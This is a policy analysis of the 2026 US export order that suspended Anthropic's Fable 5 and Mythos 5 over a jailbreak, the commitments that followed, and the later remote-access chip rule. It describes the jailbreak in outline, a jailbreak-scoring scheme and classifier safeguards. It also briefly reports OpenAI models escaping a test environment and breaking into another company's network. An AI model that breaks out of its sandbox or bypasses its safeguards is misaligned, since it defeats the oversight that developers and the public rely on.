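Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

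US officials had helped test those safeguards before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable past its safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) takes this account from David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post.

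At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick's letter instead covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees. He explained how to apply for a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

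American users could have kept access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The two sides then met almost daily. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown dealt with Lutnick, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to people quoted by Fortune (2026).

On June 26 Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick could change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so the government was in effect choosing Anthropic's customers. Fable stayed under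 the restriction even though it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable was available again the next day. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos to its other partners, including foreign ones. The government therefore kept some say over access after the license requirement ended.

### What Anthropic promised

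Lutnick listed three commitments in his June 30 letter. Anthropic announced a longer set the same day and described it as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The table compares the two sets, using the account of the letter in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

| Subject | Lutnick's letter | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Detect and address security risks proactively | A new classifier against the reported jailbreak; round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for jailbreak reports |
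| New models | Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases | Early access to models and safeguards for government testers, with Anthropic staff to help them |
| Misuse | Inform the government of malicious activity | Notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse; threat reports before publication |
| Research | Not listed | Dedicated teams and computing power for joint work |
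| Industry | Not listed | Work toward a shared voluntary standard |

The new classifier was the most concrete part of the bargain. Anthropic said it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The bargain therefore changed the product customers had been using, as well as what the government would learn about it.

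Early access would give the government its best view of new models. Anthropic promised it only for models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and did not say who would decide which models qualified. Testing would take place before broad release, so officials could learn what a finished model could do, but Anthropic made no public promise to tell them when it began training one. The company had been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so the promise expanded an existing practice.

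The promise to report jailbreaks and misuse comes closer to incident reporting than anything in the published chip rules. But Anthropic set no deadline beyond acting "quickly" and did not define a "significant" jailbreak. It was drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that might eventually supply a definition. The proposed system asks:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
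- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily others could find it.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low for capability because weaker models could do the same things. It might score high for ease of use, since it mainly involved asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Officials and developers could agree on those scores and still disagree about whether the finding was serious enough to report.

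Neither list expressly covers accidents that involve no misuse. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026), five senators described how OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. If an Anthropic model did the same, the company might reasonably doubt whether this counted as "malicious activity". Rival governments would probably want to hear about such an accident more than about a customer's attempt to write malware.

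### The threat to restore the requirement

In the last paragraph of his letter, Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reconsider and reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic could therefore keep every promise and still face the restriction again if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane found no criteria for reimposing it and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

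The clause probably added little to the department's legal power, because if Lutnick could impose the requirement on June 12, he could impose it again without reserving the right. But the clause did make clear what Anthropic might lose by breaking its commitments.

That threat was considerable. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public and that investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. Few investors would ignore the risk that the government could shut off the company's best product.

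But the threat suits a major breach better than a minor one. If Anthropic reported a jailbreak two weeks late, Commerce could complain privately or restrict a product with hundreds of millions of users, with no known penalty in between. As far as anyone knows, the commitments were not conditions of a license, so a late report would presumably not violate the export regulations by itself.

It is also unclear which promises the clause covers. Lutnick referred to Anthropic's commitments to the government, but the company's public announcement was broader than his list. If Anthropic reduced the computing power it had offered for joint research, it would break a public promise, but perhaps not one Commerce accepted as part of the bargain.

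### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. To justify the order, the department has to defend several steps of reasoning that connect those provisions to a user typing a question to Fable.

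The Commerce Department has to show that it used the emerging-technology power properly. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process set out in the same section of the act. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need it, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer describes how BIS handles such letters, but it doesn't settle what the act requires before the department controls a new technology.

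The models must also count as controlled "technology". ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown noted that Lutnick hadn't identified any such item. The diffusion rule had put model weights on BIS's control list, but BIS never enforced that control. Mayer Brown concluded that this was the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

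The hardest step is to show that using a model over the internet involves an export. One Anthropic customer that sued over the order has employees in Canada. Suppose one of them asks Fable, running on a server in the United States, to summarize a contract. A few paragraphs of text go back to Canada, but the model's weights stay on the server.

BIS has long treated this kind of remote use as a service that needs no license. It took that view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026. In January, the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power, although Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already has.

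To cover foreign nationals inside the United States, the department needs the deemed-export rule, which applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sees only the model's answers. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology.

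The chance of distillation seems a weak reason to treat every answer as a release. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The department could argue that answers therefore reveal a good deal when someone collects enough of them. But engineers can also work out source code from compiled object code, with effort, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code.

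Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's outputs might be controlled technology in their own right. For example, working instructions for a cyberattack could be information necessary to use a controlled hacking tool. This argument is more promising because the user does receive the output. But it would justify controls on dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick restricted the models as a whole.

Finally, the department has to connect a risk from military intelligence in a few countries with a ban on every foreign person. Mayer Brown thought the reported hacking abilities gave the concern some factual basis but called the worldwide scope unprecedented. The government's best answer is that it couldn't know in advance which user would get past the safeguards or pass the results to Beijing. That answer depends on how weak the safeguards were, which Anthropic disputed.

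The order was easier to justify for Anthropic's foreign engineers, because an employee who can copy or inspect the weights has access to the technology itself. But a restriction limited to the weights would not have affected ordinary customers, and it might have kept some of the people best able to fix the jailbreak from working on it.

Anthropic might also have used an exception for widely disseminated software, an argument Harvard Law Review considers plausible. If letting people use Fable counts as giving them the software, Anthropic had arguably given it to the public three days before the order. The exception would help much less with Mythos, which only selected partners could use.

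The customer with staff in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, and no court seems to have ruled on the question. Anthropic had complied and negotiated. If it had kept the models online, it would have risked criminal penalties immediately, while a court might have taken months to vindicate it. The department therefore gained a great deal of leverage without having to defend its legal theory in court.

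Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could take a more orderly approach in future by publishing a control under a temporary classification, 0Y521, with public technical thresholds. Companies would then know which models concerned the government, but BIS would still have to show that remote use is an export.

### The security case and the suspicion of politics

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that an administration official told Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because they were no more capable than Mythos. Officials had also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

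Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing new. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It later tested older and weaker models on the same tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

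About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to Fortune (2026). They argued that the order took a valuable tool away from defenders.

Anthropic had an interest in the result of its tests, but it named the models and the tasks, so others with the report could repeat the work. The government published no comparable evidence. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on a risk evaluation, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, and that the assessments came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified an emergency.

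The government could still have reasonably feared a more powerful jailbreak. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so such a jailbreak of Fable could give the public some of the abilities Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. Even if Amazon's finding was harmless in itself, it might have made officials doubt that the safeguards would hold. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of attack.

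*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two standards for deciding when a model needs controls. A government can ask whether the model gives an adversary anything it couldn't get elsewhere, or it can act whenever a model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's tests are a strong defense under the first standard but nearly irrelevant under the second. The department never said which standard it was using, so other developers couldn't tell whether their own models were at risk of controls.

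Many observers suspected a political motive for the June order. In February the Pentagon had begun trying to blacklist Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness.

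In August a federal judge struck down the blacklisting as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights. The ruling makes it more believable that officials were willing to punish the company, but it concerned the Pentagon's action, not the export order. In addition, the warning about Fable came from one of Anthropic's investors, and the government soon asked OpenAI to limit a new model too. Hostility may explain the order's speed and severity better than it explains the decision to act.

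### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The framework would cover only "covered frontier models," which officials would identify through classified tests. The order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

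OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos. It had planned a general launch, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI didn't want this kind of review to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

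The government is not publicly known to have placed a license requirement on OpenAI. It got a 12-day delay and a list of users by asking, two weeks after showing what could happen to a company that refused. OpenAI never had to test whether officials could legally have stopped it.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events amount to licensing, because officials decide when a company may release a model and who gets it first. The center often opposes the administration, but others reached the same conclusion. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as an involuntary preapproval system.

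Kessler, the head of BIS, gave this argument its best support in July. When asked how the government could compel the next developer to cooperate, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's procedure. That warning makes it hard for companies to regard the procedure as voluntary.

The case for calling this licensing has limits, though. Under a licensing system, a developer knows that it must apply, roughly what it must show and when it can expect a decision. In June the government acted against one company by letter and made a request to another. Lutnick also withdrew his order without issuing a general rule for models. Other developers had a strong incentive to consult officials before a release, but no published rule required it.

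Much of the disagreement is about how the government should restrict models, more than whether it should have the power to. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against political favoritism. Anthropic repeated the point when it shut Fable down, and the Center for American Progress also thinks Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models. The five senators wanted a statute too. They asked what legal authority supported the changes officials had demanded from developers, and how the government recorded those demands.

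They also warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models. As evidence, they noted that shares in a Chinese AI laboratory roughly doubled after the order, though investors may have had other reasons to buy. European officials were frustrated at depending on Washington's decisions. These effects make the threat less credible, because the government would bear some of the harm each time it shut down a leading American model.

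Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, warned that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with the government. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of serious jailbreaks, and it lost its models for 18 days over a jailbreak that it considered minor. The next developer to find a weakness might interpret "significant" as narrowly as it can, especially if it could otherwise keep the finding internal.

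### What became of the commitments

Before the restrictions ended, Anthropic carried out one commitment by building the new classifier and giving it to CAISI to test. It also opened a program for outside researchers to report suspected jailbreaks of Fable.

There is much less evidence about the continuing duties. In an interview on September 1, Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He had imposed the restrictions himself, so his satisfaction is better evidence than a statement from the company. But he was talking about the relationship in general, two months after the bargain, and gave no details of any model Anthropic had shared or jailbreak it had reported. Relations had also improved for other reasons. The next day, Brown praised Trump's support for data centers at a government event.

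No public record appears to show how many notices Anthropic has sent or how quickly it sent them. Lutnick's three commitments are known only in outline, and Spencer Fane reported in July that their specific terms remained undisclosed. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

Commerce also seems never to have acted on its threat to restore the license requirement. Anthropic may have met its commitments in full, or Commerce may have overlooked minor failures because its only known penalty was so severe. Outsiders can't tell which, including any foreign government that might want to rely on Anthropic's reports.

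## Reporting in exchange for an exemption: the November 2026 remote-access rule

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it treated their use over the internet as an export. But BIS's 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, did not treat the use of rented computing power as an export. A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that would have needed a license to buy them, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

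On November 19, 2026, BIS restricted such rentals. The same rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts sales to American-owned companies there if the seller files reports. It is an interim final rule, meaning it took effect before the public could comment.

### A control that depends on who rents the chips

Under the BIS rule, a company now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if it knows the center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS will consider applications case by case. It did not declare that renting out computing power is itself an export. Wiley concluded that the rule narrows the old opinion considerably without entirely overturning it.

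BIS called the control a "logical extension" of its 2023 license requirement, which already covered a Chinese cloud company's data center outside China, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* notes. But a nearby Malaysian-owned data center could buy the same chips without a license and rent them to the same Chinese customers.

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by not asking who the customers are. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on customers' indirect owners.

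The control applies above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, about 760 H100s or 200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. This limit is low for training a leading model. At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a closed model's weights. A Chinese developer could still use that many chips to train smaller models or run finished ones.

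An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across its own sites. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. Those chips would be much less useful for a single large training run, because the sites would lack the fast connections it needs, but they could serve ten smaller projects.

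It is less clear whether an operator should count several small Chinese customers together. Wiley describes the threshold as applying to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rented 100 H100s from one data center, the total would exceed the limit, although no single firm would come close. A cautious operator would count the firms' combined computing power.

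### Changes of use and existing customers

If a Japanese data center buys 1,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later rents them all to a Chinese AI developer, its operator needs a license, because a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer even when the chips haven't moved. This applies even if the operator bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

The control also covers chips built into foreign-made equipment. The EAR normally exempts foreign goods with only a small share of controlled American content, but that exemption doesn't apply here.

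Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS therefore seems to be relying partly on operators' need for more chips. The threat may not deter an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because BIS doesn't consider them the same security threat. This matters to Chinese companies such as ByteDance, which runs recommendation systems and develops AI models. The same chips can run both, so an operator that relies on the exemption needs some evidence of what its customer is running. The exemption is the only part of the remote-access control that depends on the kind of work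 a customer does.

The control also restores some protection in the UAE, where the limits on Chinese remote access apparently ended in July. G42 would now need a license to rent 2,000 H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI company, because the parent's location counts. But the control doesn't by itself require G42 to report on its other customers.

### The exemption for American companies

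BIS chose the five newly listed countries because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would be diverted from them. A Malaysian-owned company's supplier therefore needs a license even if the company has no Chinese customers. A supplier to an American-owned company in the same country doesn't need one, as long as the exporter, reexporter or transferor files the reports. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

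The table applies the rule to sales of 1,000 H100s, assuming the data center has no linked sites, no other Chinese customers and no other restrictions.

| Buyer | Planned use | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned center in Malaysia | No Chinese customers | Yes, because of the country |
| American-owned center in Malaysia | No Chinese customers | No, if the seller files the reports |
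| American-owned center in Malaysia | All 1,000 chips for a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japanese-owned center in Japan | 500 chips for a Chinese AI developer | No, because 7.9 million TPP is below the threshold |
| Japanese-owned center in Japan | All 1,000 chips for a Chinese retailer's product recommendations | No, because of the recommender exemption |

In an ordinary sale, the seller files the reports and the American buyer gets the chips sooner. But a cloud company that buys chips in the United States and ships them to its own data center in Johor is the exporter, and presumably files the reports itself. Several of the largest American cloud companies also develop AI models, so the reporting duty could fall on a developer in its role as a chip exporter.

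BIS's summary of the rule mentions "certain reporting requirements" but not their contents or timetable. The rule amends Part 743 of the EAR, which contains special reporting duties for exporters, and Part 762, which covers recordkeeping. Exporters send Part 743 reports to BIS, so the reports required by the new rule probably go there too.

A seller could easily report the buyer's name, the number of chips and the delivery address. But it usually wouldn't know which developers will later rent the chips, and it has little reason to ask about American or European developers. BIS would therefore learn little about training runs from sellers' reports, even frequent ones, unless it also made buyers supply information.

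The exemption is worth more to a company that builds quickly, because without it the seller would have to wait for an interagency review that can take 90 days or longer. In these countries, American cloud companies also gain an advantage over Malaysian and Japanese competitors, whose suppliers need licenses for the same chips. BIS could probably have asked for more in return, but only up to the point where companies would rather apply for a license.

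### Disclosure by chip designers

Since January 2025, BIS has had another rule under which disclosure can bring easier treatment. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applies to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and to the firms that package and test those chips. A foundry may not know whether a customer's chip is meant for AI or who will eventually use it. BIS therefore presumes that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips designed or marketed for data centers, unless the companies involved can show otherwise.

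BIS (2026) described three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is on BIS's list of approved chip designers.
- The designer counts as "authorized" because it meets criteria in the regulations.
- An approved packaging company handles the chip and confirms that it meets the rule's technical limits.

Companies have to apply to BIS to get on the approved lists, so a designer gives the government information about itself in return for easier access to a foundry. Approval applies to the company, much as validated end-user status does, so the designer doesn't have to make its case again for every chip.

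The November 2026 rule leaves fewer of these routes open to designers in places where AI chips need a license. According to Morrison Foerster, it narrows the options for designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. A startup in Singapore that had relied on its packaging company's confirmation might now have to seek approval itself. BIS said the change would give the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

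The startup would face strong pressure to cooperate because very few factories can make the most advanced chips. Some AI developers design their own chips and could face the same questions. But the system is meant to establish who designed a chip and whether it needs a license, so a developer could satisfy BIS without disclosing anything about the models it trains.

### The formal end of the diffusion rule

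The November rule also formally rescinded the diffusion rule, 18 months after BIS announced it would not enforce that rule. The rescission removed the worldwide license requirement for AI chips, several license exceptions, and ECCN 4E091, the classification for the weights of advanced closed models. ECCN 4E091 had been the clearest published basis for controlling a developer's models. The June order against Anthropic rested on other provisions, so removing the classification doesn't settle whether Commerce could issue another such order.

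BIS kept an exception for companies that manufacture advanced computing equipment. It also kept the worldwide reach of the rule that covers foreign-made AI chips produced with American technology, and restored the license requirements that had applied to many countries, including those in the Gulf, before the diffusion rule.

The future of validated end-user status for data centers is less certain. The universal and national versions have lost their main purpose, because the country limits they let companies avoid no longer exist. But the original data-center program predates the diffusion rule, and BIS's summary of the November rule doesn't mention ending it. If it survives, it could appeal to a Malaysian operator whose supplier would otherwise need a license for every order.

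It could also give BIS better information than the new exemption does, because repealing the diffusion rule's changes might bring back the 2024 duty to describe each customer's work. A Malaysian operator could then have to tell BIS more about an American developer's work than an American competitor in the same city would.

### The government's case and the objections

BIS argued that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train and run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It had reason to worry about rentals in Southeast Asia. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that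 Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia totaled $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

The administration had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to Chinese companies that same year, which makes it harder to argue that Chinese access is intolerable in itself. Those sales required a license and a list of remote users, but a Chinese company could avoid both by renting similar chips in Malaysia. The new control makes more sense as a way to bring rentals under the same kind of review than as an attempt to end Chinese access.

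The loophole was real and well known, and officials had been considering such a rule for some time, but the timing made it look like a response to scandal. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier, after reports about his ties to a Megaspeed executive, among other matters. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reported that his departure had heightened concern about rented chips in Southeast Asia. The scandal may have hastened the rule, which The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested could help the department answer its critics.

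Industry lawyers have questioned how the rule treats past business, with Morrison Foerster calling some of BIS's assertions about earlier data-center deals with Chinese remote users "contestable". As recently as May 2026, BIS guidance had let legitimate data-center operators continue existing uses that complied with the EAR, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). An operator that had relied on BIS's earlier opinions could fairly complain if the government now treated the same rentals as unlawful. That complaint is weaker against a license requirement for future service, since the opinions never promised that the rules would stay the same.

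Morrison Foerster also advised companies to comment on the threshold and on how the rule combines linked data centers. Both could be expensive to apply. An operator may have to trace the ownership of a customer's parent company, find out whether a reseller is acting for someone else, and keep a running total of the computing power that Chinese customers use. It might instead turn away all Chinese business, including rentals that need no license. Companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment, so BIS could still revise these provisions.

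Malaysia has the most obvious reason to object, because it has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021 and analysts warned that tighter controls could slow the industry's growth. Yet Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). His response suggests that a host government will accept considerable American supervision to keep receiving chips. It doesn't show that Malaysia thought the rule was fair, since BIS had warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

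BIS will have to review the license applications, but it said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." If BIS officials had little say in the design, they may have to run a system they don't have the staff or information to manage.

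### What BIS could learn about developers

The remote-access control requires data center operators to know more about their Chinese customers than the exemption requires sellers to know about their American customers. An operator has to establish who owns a Chinese customer and how much computing power the customer uses. If the operator applies for a license, BIS can ask for more, such as the purpose of a training run, and can require regular updates as a condition of approval. An operator that keeps its Chinese customers below the threshold needs no license, and BIS may learn nothing about them.

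This could eventually give Washington a useful view of Chinese AI development abroad, but it would do little to help Washington inform Beijing about American AI development. If OpenAI rented 100,000 chips from an American-owned data center in Malaysia, the seller's reports might show where the chips went, but neither the exemption nor the remote-access control is aimed at what OpenAI would train on them. If OpenAI rented from a Malaysian-owned center instead, the supplier would need a license, and BIS could make that license conditional on the operator reporting large training runs.

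BIS could reduce that difference by making the American exemption depend on reports from buyers as well as sellers. It could ask a buyer to give notice before the buyer or any of its customers used more than a set number of chips for one training run. American companies would have a reason to agree if the alternative was a license for every large order. But a developer could still avoid the duty by training at home.

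## How license conditions are checked and enforced

Once licensed AI chips reach the buyer, the government has workable ways to check where they are. It has weaker ways to check who is using them, and very little that shows what the user is doing.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ten methods that they think could be in place within about a year. BIS could carry out some of the checks itself and require exporters to do others. Independent auditors could do most of the checks, but BIS doesn't yet have a system for accrediting auditors. Avellar and Grunewald based their effectiveness ratings on judgment, not trials.

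### Locating the chips

If BIS wants to know whether 1,000 H100s licensed for a data center in Malaysia are still there, the cheapest check is to trace a sample of them through invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method low because smugglers can forge documents and each resale makes the trail harder to follow. Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers aren't liable for what a reseller does later unless they know it plans to divert the goods.

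An inspector can visit the site and compare the serial numbers on the equipment with the government's records. BIS knows what exporters shipped. Validated end users must also keep an inventory for it, but ordinary buyers don't have to. Inspectors can also be fooled. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The indictment alleges that the group had already shipped the servers to China and set up non-working copies in their place, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment runs and check the identity of everyone who meets them.

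Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake. The auditor can ask staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to use a recording or an AI-generated feed.

BIS could also demand that the operator send back particular chips, chosen at random, within 24 to 48 hours. The operator would ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which would check them and return them. If 100 of the 1,000 chips had gone to China and BIS asked for 20, the chance of requesting at least one missing chip would be:

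1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent

With ten chips missing, the chance of detection falls to about 18 percent, so random returns are likely to catch large diversions but not small ones. They would cause little disruption because data centers already replace faulty chips, but embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a swapped serial number.

The remaining method is the ping test that BIS suggested in 2025, which estimates a chip's distance from a server by timing the chip's reply. Each advanced chip has a secret cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers. A rudimentary version already exists for the H100. The test can't locate a chip in a crate or warehouse, so it wouldn't reveal a diversion on the way to the data center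 until the chip failed to appear there. A smuggler might also use a fast private line to make a distant chip seem nearer, or take over one of the timing servers.

### Identifying the customer

To check a buyer, the exporter collects its registration, owners, directors and intended use, and compares the names with US restricted-party lists. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose a deeper search of corporate records with commercial software that looks for hidden links between companies. An accredited auditor could then confirm the exporter had done this properly. BIS could match the auditor's reports against shipping records to find large customers the exporter had left out.

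These searches rely on existing records, so they can miss a new front company. They also happen before the sale. If the Malaysian operator passes every check in January and rents its chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in June, the exporter's file will still show no problem. Only the operator is likely to notice the new customer, and it has a financial reason not to report it because it earns money from the rental.

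### Establishing the use

An auditor can check whether a customer's stated plans fit its known business. A small biology laboratory that rents 1,000 H100s would attract attention, but a front company could claim to be a software firm.

Auditors could also examine a cloud company's allocation logs and bills to work out how much computation each customer received. The formula is:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds × number of chips

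By this calculation, 1,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40 percent of their peak would perform about 10^24 operations, or 1 percent of the threshold at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights. Avellar and Grunewald treated this audit mainly as a tool for the future, but the November 2026 rule on remote access gives it an immediate use. That rule's threshold is based on the computing power a Chinese customer can use, not the operations it performs over time, so auditors would mostly need the allocation logs. A customer could still divide its work among several cloud companies, and no auditor would see the total unless the companies shared information.

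Software can help distinguish AI training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers using signs such as power consumption and network traffic have recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those results came from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against a customer trying to disguise its work. Meters built into the chip might be more reliable, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

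Even a perfect meter would show only the size of a training run, so the government would still have to test the finished model or rely on the developer's account of it.

### BIS's staff and the scale of smuggling

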